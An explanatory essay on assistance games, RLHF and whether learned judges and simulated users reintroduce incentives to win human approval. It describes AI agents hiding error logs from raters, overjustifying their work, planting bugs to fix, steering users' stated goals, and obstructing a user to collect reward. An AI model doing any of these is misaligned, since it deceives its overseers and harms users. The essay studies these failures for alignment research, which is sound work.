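# Whether deep-learning versions of assistance games bring back the incentive to win human approval

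## Assistance games, approval as a reward, and the question between them

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The assistant has to work that out, largely from what the human does. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) proposed a version called the hidden-goal Markov decision process and tried it on, among other things, a tool that guesses which folder a computer user is looking for. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the human a full player who can choose to teach the assistant. The simplest kind of assistance game is still called CIRL, after that paper's title.

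For years researchers solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, then trained a neural network on a house-building game in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals, and sketched how a similar method might train chatbots. In the sketch, one language model plays the user and another judges whether the assistant completed the task. Assistance games had been appealing because they do not reward an assistant for looking helpful. It is less obvious that this still holds when learned models play the user and judge the assistant's work.

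### A reward built from ratings

Assistance games would replace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have used on ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model, a network that predicts which output people will prefer. Developers then train the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

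The fitting step needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they choose noisily in favour of the better option:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B)))

Here G is the total reward of a run, β measures how reliably the rater picks the better run, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two runs are equally good, the rater picks each with probability 1/2, and as the gap in G grows, the probability of picking the better run approaches 1. The gaps in G can therefore be inferred from the rater's choices. With unlimited comparisons from raters who see everything, this determines G up to a constant, which is all the training step needs.

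Raters usually see only part of what an AI does in a run. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a rater who forms a belief about the unseen part and compares runs by their expected reward under that belief. Standard RLHF doesn't correct for this, so it learns how good each run looks to the rater and then trains the AI to maximise that.

Their example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and can discard its error messages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an untouched machine is worth 0 and a botched installation −5. A rater who reads an error message values the run at −5. A rater who sees no error message, and thinks it 80% likely that the agent never touched the machine, values the run at −1. With β = 1, the rater prefers the log without the error message about 98 times in 100, although both machines are equally broken. The reward model learns to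 score hidden failures above reported ones, and the agent learns to hide its errors.

The problem can arise even when the rater is careful, because an ordinary rater's score depends on what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would allow for the hidden errors and rate correctly, but they call that case unrealistic.

### The game itself

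The definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use has these parts:

- a set of world states, S;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the assistant;
- a set Θ of possible goals, from which each game draws one goal, θ, that only the human sees;
- a reward R(s, aH, aR; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and the goal, and which both players receive;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

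A game begins with a draw of a starting state and a goal from a fixed distribution p(s₁, θ). On each turn both players act, both collect R, and the world moves to a new state. The human's policy πH gives the probability of each action in a given state under a given goal. The assistant's policy πR can use the whole history of states and actions, but not θ. Together they earn the joint expected return

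J(πH, πR) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aHₜ, aRₜ; θ) ]

The goal can be anything that encodes the task. In Minecraft it is a blueprint. For a coding assistant it could be a set of tests the finished program should pass.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example with office supplies. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human with θ = 0.52 barely prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. A robot that expects people to behave this way concludes that θ is above one half, takes the average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. If both players instead understand one paperclip and one staple to mean "no strong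 preference", she makes one of each, losing 0.04 on her own turn and gaining 3.2 on the robot's.

So her choice matters mainly for what the robot learns from it. The claim at issue is that what the human does is evidence about θ, not the reward itself. If the robot made 90 paperclips and convinced her that it had made 50 of each, its reward would still be 46.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that "the robot's payoff is exactly the human's actual reward". Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive.

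Fooling the human gains the assistant nothing in itself. The assistant can still have reasons to care about her beliefs, because she acts on them and her actions affect the reward they share, but her opinion of its work is not one of those reasons. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) describes a version of the game with no ratings. The human's only meaningful move is to announce the entire reward function, and until then the assistant has to act without learning anything more about it.

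*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the objection that CIRL replaces the problem of writing down a reward function with that of writing down a prior over reward functions. Somebody has to supply the possible goals, their probabilities and a way to compute R for each. This is easy when the goals are about paperclips, but nobody knows how to compute R for "help this person plan a difficult conversation", so the chatbot version uses a judge.

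### Fixing the human's side

There are two ways to solve an assistance game. One is to look for the best pair of policies, so that the human's way of signalling and the assistant's way of reading the signals fit together. The other is to hold the human's policy fixed and look for the best response, which is the assistant policy that earns the highest J alongside it.

Fixing πH leaves the assistant as the only decision-maker. The human's next action becomes a chance event whose probability depends on the state and θ, so mathematically she is part of the environment. Because the assistant can observe everything except θ, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of decision-making when part of the state is hidden. Fern and colleagues describe their version as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one per goal, that share the same states.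 The assistant faces one of these problems but cannot observe which. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding a best response in an assistance game is equivalent to solving a POMDP of this kind, which Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP.

The assistant keeps a belief, a probability for each goal, and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × πH(aH | s, θ)

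Suppose a coding assistant thinks a user is equally likely to want speed or readable code. It expects 60% of users who want speed to ask about running time, compared with 15% of those who want readability. If the user asks about running time, the assistant's belief that she wants speed rises to 80%. These percentages come from the assistant's model of people, and with different ones the same question would support a different conclusion. The assistant's belief therefore depends on the user's entire policy, including what she would have done under other goals, as well as on the action she took. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

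In a CIRL game, an optimal robot needs to remember only the current state and this belief, but finding the optimal behaviour can be hard. Fern and colleagues proved that their hidden-goal problems are PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even when only the user is random. In 2026 Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the two-player problem, in which human and assistant both learn. The paper compares the algorithms' performance with a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned in hindsight.

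Large systems use a less demanding method. Laidlaw and colleagues build a model of how people play, freeze it, and train the assistant as a best response to it. This again treats the human as part of the environment, as Fern and colleagues did, and it makes the assistant's understanding of people only as good as the frozen model. In 2021, before anyone had scaled up such systems, Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Daniel Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and that designing a current system as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce existential risk. He said this was because the inference methods of the time could not track uncertainty about goals well enough for systems powerful enough to be a threat.

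### Approval-style incentives, and what they are not

RLHF and assistance games are not fully distinct. Lang and colleagues point out that RLHF can count as a special case of an assistance problem, one where the human's only actions are statements of preference. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes RLHF as an algorithm for solving assistance games. On this reading, the driver-installing agent goes wrong because the fitting step interprets the rater's statements using a human model that wrongly assumes she saw the whole run. Calling a training setup an assistance game therefore tells us very little about whether it rewards winning approval, so we have to look at how it computes the score.

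An assistant has an *approval-style incentive* if it can raise its training score by changing the judgment of a person, or of a model standing in for one, without improving the outcome under the real goal. For example, a coding assistant has this incentive if it can raise its score by suppressing a program's error messages so that a reviewer rates a broken patch as working. The definition covers only what the score rewards, not whether a trained assistant finds and uses the opportunity or intends anything by it.

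An assistant can exploit a flawed score without seeking anyone's approval. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "overoptimization" for any case where optimised behaviour scores well on the specified objective and badly on the true one. The term covers incentives to win approval, but also scoring errors in which nobody judges anything. In the textbook case, a vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. A coding assistant that gets a point per bug fixed can similarly plant bugs and fix them. Laidlaw and colleagues found a possible real example when they tried rewarding their Minecraft assistant only for its own actions. They warn in a footnote that such an assistant might gain by preventing the human from building, which it could do without misleading anyone.

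In *evidence steering*, the assistant pushes its belief about the goal toward one that is easy to score well on, instead of finding out which goal is true. A coding assistant that can't tell whether the user wants a quick patch or a full rewrite might ask leading questions until the quick patch looks like the request. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* analyses this fault in systems that learn their reward function while they act. Treating reward as evidence about the goal, instead of as the objective, doesn't necessarily remove the fault. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed agents that treat the reward signal as information about a hidden utility function, but these agents still needed a constraint, defined in terms of their beliefs, to remove the incentive to cheat.

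Two thought experiments help to tell the faults apart. If the reviewer could see all of the code and everything it does, suppressing errors would no longer raise the assistant's reward, but planting bugs would raise it as much as before, because the bug counter never relied on a reviewer. If the assistant were instead told the real goal before it started, leading questions would have no purpose, but suppressing errors would work just as well on a reviewer who couldn't see them. A single system can have several of these faults. If the same judge uses the chat to decide both what the user wanted and whether she got it, the system is open to both evidence steering and approval-seeking.

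There are three views on whether assistance games with learned parts give the assistant an incentive to win human approval. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this incentive to be weak or absent, because the training program samples the user's goal and can score the assistant against it regardless of what the user believes. Others would reply that a learned judge and a simulated user are stand-ins for human judgement, so an assistant can exploit their mistakes much as an RLHF-trained model exploits those of its raters. The most sceptical view is that even a flawless score would not be enough, because training a network on an assistance game cannot guarantee that it will reason about the user's goal as the game's ideal assistant does.

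## The view that a sampled goal keeps the incentive out

To score an assistant's work for a real user, someone has to ask that user, or a person like her, how it went, because nobody else knows what she wanted. In a simulated assistance game, the training program samples the goal itself, so it can score the work without human feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues base their argument on this difference.

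After training, the assistant will meet real people whose goals are not available to any program. But it will no longer receive rewards then, unless its developers keep training it on those people's feedback. So the reward that matters is the one used during training, which a program can compute exactly wherever it can compare the outcome with the goal.

To put this into practice, Laidlaw and colleagues built a game where that comparison is possible and an algorithm that can learn from it. Two of them, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, had also worked on the original CIRL paper.

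### The building game

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game is a simplified version of Minecraft that runs about 100 times as fast. Its world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each location holds one of ten block types, including air. On each turn, the user and the assistant can each stay put, move one step, place a block or break one. There are more than 20,000 actions if every location and block type is counted separately, but most are impossible at any given moment.

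The goal θ is a blueprint of a house. The blueprints come from an earlier study in which people could build any house they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger ones to fit the grid. The user sees the blueprint, but the assistant sees only the world and the user's actions in it, and the two cannot talk. The assistant can still help in some ways early on, such as by digging out a foundation once the user has marked its outline, but adding the final decorations takes much more specific knowledge of the blueprint.

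The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current world s into the blueprint θ. If a turn changes the world from s to s′, both players receive

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its text makes the sign clear.) A correct action gives both players +1 and an incorrect one gives both −1, no matter who took it.

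Each reward is the fall in distance at that step, so the rewards over a game add up, before discounting, to the total fall in distance. An assistant that places a wrong block and then breaks it gets −1 followed by +1, so it can't gain by making a mess and clearing it up, as the vacuum robot could. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Laidlaw and colleagues chose, it loses 0.05. The distance also doesn't depend on what the user thinks.

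### How AssistanceZero learns

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried training the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), but it failed. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method in which the assistant plays many games and the actions that led to higher reward become more likely. An untrained assistant that can't see the blueprint places most of its blocks wrongly, so the easiest thing for it to learn from its early rewards is to stop building. The shared reward also includes points from the user's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly, so it is harder to tell which of the assistant's own actions helped. They suspect that PPO struggled because the assistant had to learn from this noisy signal both to predict the house and to act on the prediction at the same time.

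AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by looking ahead through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules, which determine the position each move leads to and who has won. In the building game, the next position depends on what the user does, and the reward depends on a blueprint that the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both.

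It uses one neural network with a memory of the game so far. The network takes in the history h and has four outputs, which machine learning researchers call heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the discounted reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for every location in the grid, the probability of each block type in the blueprint.
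- The human-action head gives the probability of each action the user might take next.

Because the goal head treats each location separately, the network never has to list 10^400 houses.

Before each action, the assistant runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations of the game. In training it runs 100 simulations per action, and each one goes like this:

1. Starting from the current history, the search picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N / (1 + n). Q is the average return from earlier simulations that tried a, π is the policy head's probability for a, N is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, and n is the number of those that chose a. The second term favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly it does so.
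2. It draws a user action from the human-action head's probabilities and works out the resulting world.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's probabilities.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that it hasn't visited before, and there it runs the network to get fresh predictions.
5. It passes the estimated rewards, plus the value head's estimate of what would follow, back up the tree to update the averages.

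The assistant then favours the actions that the search chose most often.

In the third step, for example, suppose the goal head gives an empty location a 70% chance of being stone in the blueprint and a 30% chance of staying empty. Placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance of stone is only 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait and see what the user does.

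The search treats the user's actions slightly differently from the assistant's. If it simulates her placing a stone block, it updates its predictions before valuing that action, because she knows the blueprint and her choice is evidence about it. The assistant's own action provides no evidence about the blueprint, so the search can value it using the predictions from before the turn.

Training alternates between playing games with this search and adjusting the network to reduce a loss, a measure of its errors. At each step of a game, the loss is

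L = D(search ‖ policy head) + 0.01 (V(h) − G)² − 3 log p(θ | h) + λ D(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ | h)) − log p(aH | h)

D measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term moves the policy head toward the actions the search weighted most heavily. The second compares the value head's estimate, V(h), with G, the discounted reward the two players went on to collect. The third is large when the goal head gave the real blueprint a low probability, and the last is large when the human-action head gave the user's action a low probability.

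The goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the fourth term keeps its predictions close to p_old, the predictions the network made when it played the game. The term's weight, λ, rises from 0 to 30 over training.

The parts of the system learn from different data:

| Part | What it learns to match | Where that comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Goal head | The blueprint | The training program's own draw |
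| Value head | The reward that followed | A calculation from the blueprint |
| Human-action head | The user's next action | The simulated user |
| Policy head | The search's preferred actions | A search that relies on the network's predictions |
| Simulated user | What people do when they build | 18 recorded games, plus planning |

No part of the assistant learns from a rating. The training program corrects the goal head's mistakes about the house using the blueprint itself. The policy head learns from the blueprint less directly, because it copies the search, which uses predicted rewards. The blueprint therefore shapes the assistant's actions only through the goal and value heads, and the assistant's policy can be only as good as their predictions.

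### Where people come in

Five people supplied the 18 recorded games. In half, the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint. People also designed the houses, but neither the designers nor the players told the training program whether an assistant had done well. The recordings show how people build when they have a particular house in mind.

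Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build houses efficiently through reinforcement learning, without the recordings. They built much faster than the human subjects, finishing 99% and 100% of the house in ten minutes compared with the subjects' 80%, and they predicted people's actions badly. Three others learned by imitation, one from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from all 18. These predicted people's actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and the one trained on all 18 games finished only 41% of the house in ten minutes.

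The remaining three used piKL, which searches ahead for actions that earn reward, as AlphaZero does, but uses the imitation model's predictions to guide the search. The simulated user therefore plans ahead without straying far from what a person might do. The version that drew on all 18 games finished 75% of the house in ten minutes. Its cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was 1.98 for people building alone, compared with 1.89 for the best imitation model and 12.23 for the worse of the two efficient builders. Assistants trained with piKL users also performed best when paired with other human models, so Laidlaw and colleagues chose the 18-game version for their main comparisons.

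The assistant got far more practice with simulated users than the recordings could have given it. In Laidlaw and colleagues' setup, training ran for 500 rounds, with 64 steps per round in each of 256 parallel games, or about 8.2 million steps. Over that many steps, an assistant could learn to depend on a simulated user's quirks, and a correct blueprint doesn't make the user more realistic. For example, the piKL user plans as though the assistant will do nothing. She reacts to what it has built, but she doesn't choose her actions to teach it anything.

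### What the assistant could do

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistants on houses that had not appeared in training, with one set of tests using a user that only imitates people and another using the piKL user. In the table below, supervised fine-tuning means training a network to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games. Before this step, the network had learned to predict builders' actions without seeing their blueprints.

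| Simulated user | Assistant | Share of house the assistant built | User's place and break actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | – | 200 |
| Imitation only | PPO baseline | 0.0% | 203 |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |
| piKL | None | – | 245 |
| piKL | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.9% | 241 |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The piKL user takes more actions because she gets more done. Alone, she completes 90% of the house, while the user who only imitates completes about 71%. With AssistanceZero's help, that second user completes about 80% and takes 42 fewer actions.

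The PPO baseline received the same blueprint-based reward as AssistanceZero but was useless. So removing the reward for approval doesn't by itself make an assistant helpful, and an assistant can fall well short of the best response without any incentive to mislead. In the repeated game where human and assistant both learn, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best pair's reward in the long run, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

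AssistanceZero depended on its memory. A version without it built −0.6% of the house, meaning that its mistakes slightly outweighed its useful work, while the full version built 25.2% in the same comparison, as one would expect if the assistant works out the house from the user's past actions. The search was no longer necessary after training. Using the policy head alone, the assistant built 27.3% of the house, so it did just as well without explicitly averaging over possible blueprints before it acted. On PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* page, the developers suggest running it this way on computers without a graphics processor.

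Next, sixteen people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned assistant and with an expert human. Laidlaw and colleagues note that none of the assistants, including the human expert, had seen the houses before. Participants rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections. In one game, it had built the walls one block too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it helped her break the others.

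That correction illustrates the incentive that Laidlaw and colleagues have in mind. The assistant had lost a point for each extra block and could regain those points only by removing the blocks. It would not have benefited if the player had failed to notice the mistake. The researchers collected the ratings of 3.1 and 1.7 after training, so an assistant that charmed its players could have improved its ratings but not its reward.

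Still, none of these experiments measures deception. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with an RLHF-trained assistant, mostly for practical reasons. Developers usually apply RLHF to a single agent and collect comparisons of single responses. In Minecraft, that would mean asking people whether the assistant should have moved left or up, and more than half of its actions are such movements.

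Even with an RLHF baseline, the building game would have been a poor test for deception. The simulated user receives the whole grid, the blueprint and a record of who last changed each block, and the assistant has no way to tell the user anything false. The problem in the driver-installing example arose because the rater couldn't see a log. In the building game there is hardly anything to conceal, so an RLHF-trained assistant might have behaved honestly too. The results show that an assistant can learn to help from a reward that doesn't depend on approval. The claim that such a reward leaves no reason to deceive is based on how the program computes the reward, and nobody has tested it in this game.

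### If the reward is not shared

The argument also depends on the two players receiving the same reward. Laidlaw and colleagues report that with the shared reward, their PPO assistant mostly moved around, did nothing, or repeatedly placed and broke the same block. They then tried rewarding it only for its own place and break actions, which helped a little. Combining this change with an extra training signal for choosing the right block type, and removing the network's memory, raised the assistant's share of the house to 7.2%.

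Laidlaw and colleagues warn in a footnote that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous", since it might gain by keeping the user from building. Suppose a house needs 100 more blocks, and the user would place 60 and the assistant 40. With a shared reward, the assistant gets 100 whoever does the work. If only its own actions count, it gets 40, but it could get up to 100 by obstructing the user and building everything itself.

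The footnote doesn't mention a related problem. When the user places a wrong block and the assistant breaks it, the shared reward is −1 and then +1, which adds up to zero. An assistant that received only its own points would get the +1 but not the −1. It would score higher with a user who made many mistakes, so it would have a reason to confuse her.

AssistanceZero kept the shared reward, and the researchers used the altered version only as a comparison. But they understood the danger, as their footnote shows, and still made the change because the correct reward was hard to learn from. A company with a product to ship could easily face the same pressure.

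### From blueprints to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how future work could apply assistance games to chatbots. The actions are messages, which the user and the assistant take turns sending until the user ends the conversation. The state is the conversation so far. The goals are written descriptions of tasks people might want help with, which developers would collect in a large dataset. A language model, possibly with extra training on real chats, reads one of these descriptions and plays the user. When the conversation ends, another language model reads the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task.

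Suppose the description asks for a weekend trip that costs less than £500. The assistant proposes one that costs £620 and says it is within budget. The simulated user doesn't add up the prices, thanks the assistant and leaves. If her satisfaction were the reward, the assistant would have done well. A judge with the description can add up the prices and fail the plan. The false claim also hurt the assistant somewhat, because a user who had noticed the problem might have said which parts of the trip she could do without.

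The proposal also gives the assistant a reason to ask questions. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and the assistant earns a reward of 1 only if it acts on the right one. Guessing has an expected reward of 0.5. Asking first delays the reward by a turn, which reduces it to 0.95 under the discount factor from Minecraft, if the user answers clearly. RLHF usually rewards the assistant for a single response, and raters may well prefer a confident guess to a question.

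Laidlaw and colleagues expect "less incentive for deception" in the chatbot version, because the judge would be as powerful as the assistant and would know the task. They don't claim that the incentive would disappear. They could make a stronger claim about Minecraft, where comparing two grids of blocks requires no judgement. The chatbot version still has a sampled goal, but that goal affects the reward only through a model's reading of the conversation, which could be wrong.

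Their other suggestion, a coding assistant whose goal is a set of tests, is closer to Minecraft. If the user can't see some of the tests, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs that she would never notice. For example, a program might work on the three examples she tries but crash when a file is empty. An assistant that keeps quiet about the crash satisfies her but fails a hidden test, which it could have passed by fixing the crash or asking her what should happen with an empty file. The tests can still be incomplete or wrong, and an assistant could exploit that, but not by winning anyone's approval.

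Language models have already trained on a task with the same structure as an assistance game, although Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) don't call it one. In *SWEET-RL*, an assistant writes Python functions of up to 50 lines for a simulated user. It starts with a general description that leaves out details such as how to handle unusual inputs. The user, played by another language model, can see a finished reference program and answers the assistant's questions about it, but doesn't write code. After at most ten rounds, the assistant gets a reward of 1 or 0 based on ten hidden tests.

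Their method also uses the hidden goal during training. A second model, the critic, sees the reference solution and learns to score each of the assistant's turns, and the assistant learns from those scores. Zhou and colleagues train the critic with the same kind of logistic formula that RLHF applies to raters' choices, but the better of two conversations is the one whose result scored higher against the reference, so no rater is involved. The method improved success and win rates by six percentage points over other ways of training assistants for long conversations. So a sampled goal can be a practical source of reward for language models, at least when the task is to write a short program.

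Scoring the assistant's work is harder when the product is something people look at. Zhou and colleagues also had the assistant design web pages, and they scored each page by its similarity to a reference page according to CLIP, a neural network that represents images as lists of numbers. The program still has the exact goal, but a learned model measures how close the assistant came to it.

Another difficulty is that people often don't have a complete goal when they start talking. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, object that existing assistance games assume a fixed goal from a predefined set. Their example is a shopper who begins by asking for cake ingredients, decides on a vanilla cake for 12, and mentions that it can't contain dairy only after the assistant asks. They propose a version of the game in which the user has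 a changing set of goals in plain language, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has met.

Letting the user's goals change in response to what the assistant says is more realistic, but the assistant could then raise its reward by talking her into goals that are easy to meet. It would gain nothing from this if the program had drawn her goal before the conversation and scored the result against it. With a fixed goal, however, the assistant never practises with people who change their minds for good reasons. Ma and colleagues don't train an assistant on their changing reward. They use language models to propose and rank possible goals during the conversation, so their experiments don't show whether a trained assistant would steer users toward easy goals.

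Some later work on simulated users replaces tests with model judges. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the reward for a conversation is the average of two language models' scores from 0 to 10. The researchers used other judges for the final evaluation because an assistant can overfit to the biases of the judges it trained with. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user's own feedback on each turn instead of from a separate judge. Small assistants trained this way did better on a checklist of task requirements than those trained with a separate judge, and training took much less computation. But the reward is again a user's opinion of the assistant's work, so Laidlaw and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to this method.

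## The view that learned judges and simulated users bring the incentive back

If RLHF counts as a way of solving assistance games, as Emmons and colleagues and Lang and colleagues suggest, then developers already use an approximation of these games at scale, and it rewards approval. Adapting an assistance game for large-scale training therefore doesn't automatically preserve what made it attractive.

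Someone who shares Laidlaw and colleagues' optimism could answer that RLHF is a poor approximation, and that a better one would include what RLHF leaves out. Whether this works depends on what RLHF leaves out and how much of it a chatbot version would include.

### Treating a learned reward as the truth

In an exactly solved assistance game, the assistant learns about the goal while acting on what it has learned so far. In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model and then treat its score as the real reward.

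Suppose raters have consistently preferred logs without error messages. They may dislike clutter, in which case suppressing an error is worth +1 to them. Or they may want working programs and take a clean log as a sign of one, in which case suppressing an error is worth −5. If the clutter explanation is 80% likely, an assistant that accounts for both explanations values suppression at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 and leaves the message alone. A reward model that uses only the more likely explanation gives suppression +1.

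The exact game would also let the assistant learn from what happens next. If the user discovers a crash and complains, her complaint is evidence about θ. In RLHF the reward model stays the same while the assistant trains, so a complaint matters only if the reward model happens to give low scores to conversations that contain one. Developers can collect new comparisons and refit the reward model, but until they do, the assistant has an incentive to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

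People in the field have long discussed the danger of this two-stage approach. The LessWrong essay *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* says people once considered inferring a reward function from a huge database of human behaviour and then training an AI to maximise it. The essay calls this a very naive sketch of an alignment strategy and presents CIRL as an attempt to address some of its problems.

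The chatbot version that Laidlaw and colleagues propose avoids the confusion about clutter, because the program samples the goal θ and no one has to infer it from ratings. But training still treats a learned model's output as the truth. An RLHF reward model computes a score r(x) from a conversation x, and the judge computes r(x, θ) from a conversation and a goal. The sceptical case is that adding θ doesn't fix the main problem, which arises in Lang and colleagues' analysis even though the rater already knows exactly what she wants.

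### How a rater who knows the goal goes wrong

Lang and colleagues give their rater a correct value G(s) for every possible run s. From the part she sees, an observation o, she assigns a probability B(s′ | o) to each run s′ that she thinks might have produced it. The run then looks as good to her as the average over those possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

Her overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and her underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which it falls below G. A policy's real value J and apparent value J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs over the runs it produces, and each kind of error is averaged in the same way. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF picks the policy with the highest J_obs.

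Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this policy can go wrong, both relative to a policy that is truly optimal:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the rater's average overestimation error is larger, and J_obs is higher.
- *Overjustification*: the rater's average underestimation error is smaller, and J is lower.

In *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Scott Emmons, who worked on both papers, explained these terms to Filan with the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. It is deceptive inflation if he sweeps the dirt under the couch, because the house then looks cleaner than it is. It is overjustification if he keeps carrying his broom through the living room so that his parents can see him working. He is still cleaning, but he takes longer and blocks the television.

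Neither definition requires an intention to mislead. Emmons said that he and his colleagues deliberately avoided claims about the agent's reasoning, and that an agent could learn such behaviour by trial and error. Filan pointed out that whether a policy counts as deceptive then depends partly on how badly the human reasons. For example, a robot might open a refrigerator and somehow convince the human that it had cleaned the house. Emmons replied that RLHF would not select for this behaviour unless it earned the robot better feedback.

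Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF's favourite policy isn't truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject. They assume that the same run always produces the same observation. The proof rests on a simple identity:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The policy RLHF selects looks better than the truly optimal policy, so its J_obs is higher, but its J is lower. The difference E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger for the selected policy. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

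This result is mostly algebra, so it is hard to avoid. The identity doesn't require a human rater, so it applies equally to a language model that scores conversations against a known goal. But it doesn't determine how large the errors are. The theorem doesn't apply if the policy that looks best is the best. A judge that makes only small mistakes can also cause only small losses.

The theorem also describes the best policy for the learned reward, which real training may never reach. But some of its assumptions favour RLHF. Lang and colleagues don't model the agent telling the rater what it has done, which chatbots do all the time. Their result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

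### The hidden error log in numbers

In the full version of the driver-installing example, the agent first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It may then try to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way lowers the user's payoff by a further r.

If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Let q be the probability she gives to a hidden failure. A visible failure looks to her like a loss of 5, and a silent log looks like an average loss of q(5 + r). Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever

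q < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the agent has an incentive to hide a failure unless the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

The table shows this calculation for two cases, both with r = 1. In the first pair of columns, the installation succeeds 50% of the time and q is 50%. In the second pair, it succeeds 10% of the time and q is 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | Real value (trusting rater) | Apparent value (trusting rater) | Real value (suspicious rater) | Apparent value (suspicious rater) |
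|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting rater, RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors, which looks 1 point better to the rater than showing them but is actually half a point worse. The suspicious rater avoids that problem but leads the agent to attempt an installation it should skip. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, because CUDA will probably fail, but then the log would show nothing about CUDA and she would assume the agent was hiding a failure. So it tries to install CUDA anyway, to show her that it isn't hiding anything. Making a judge more suspicious could have the same effect if the judge still can't see what happened.

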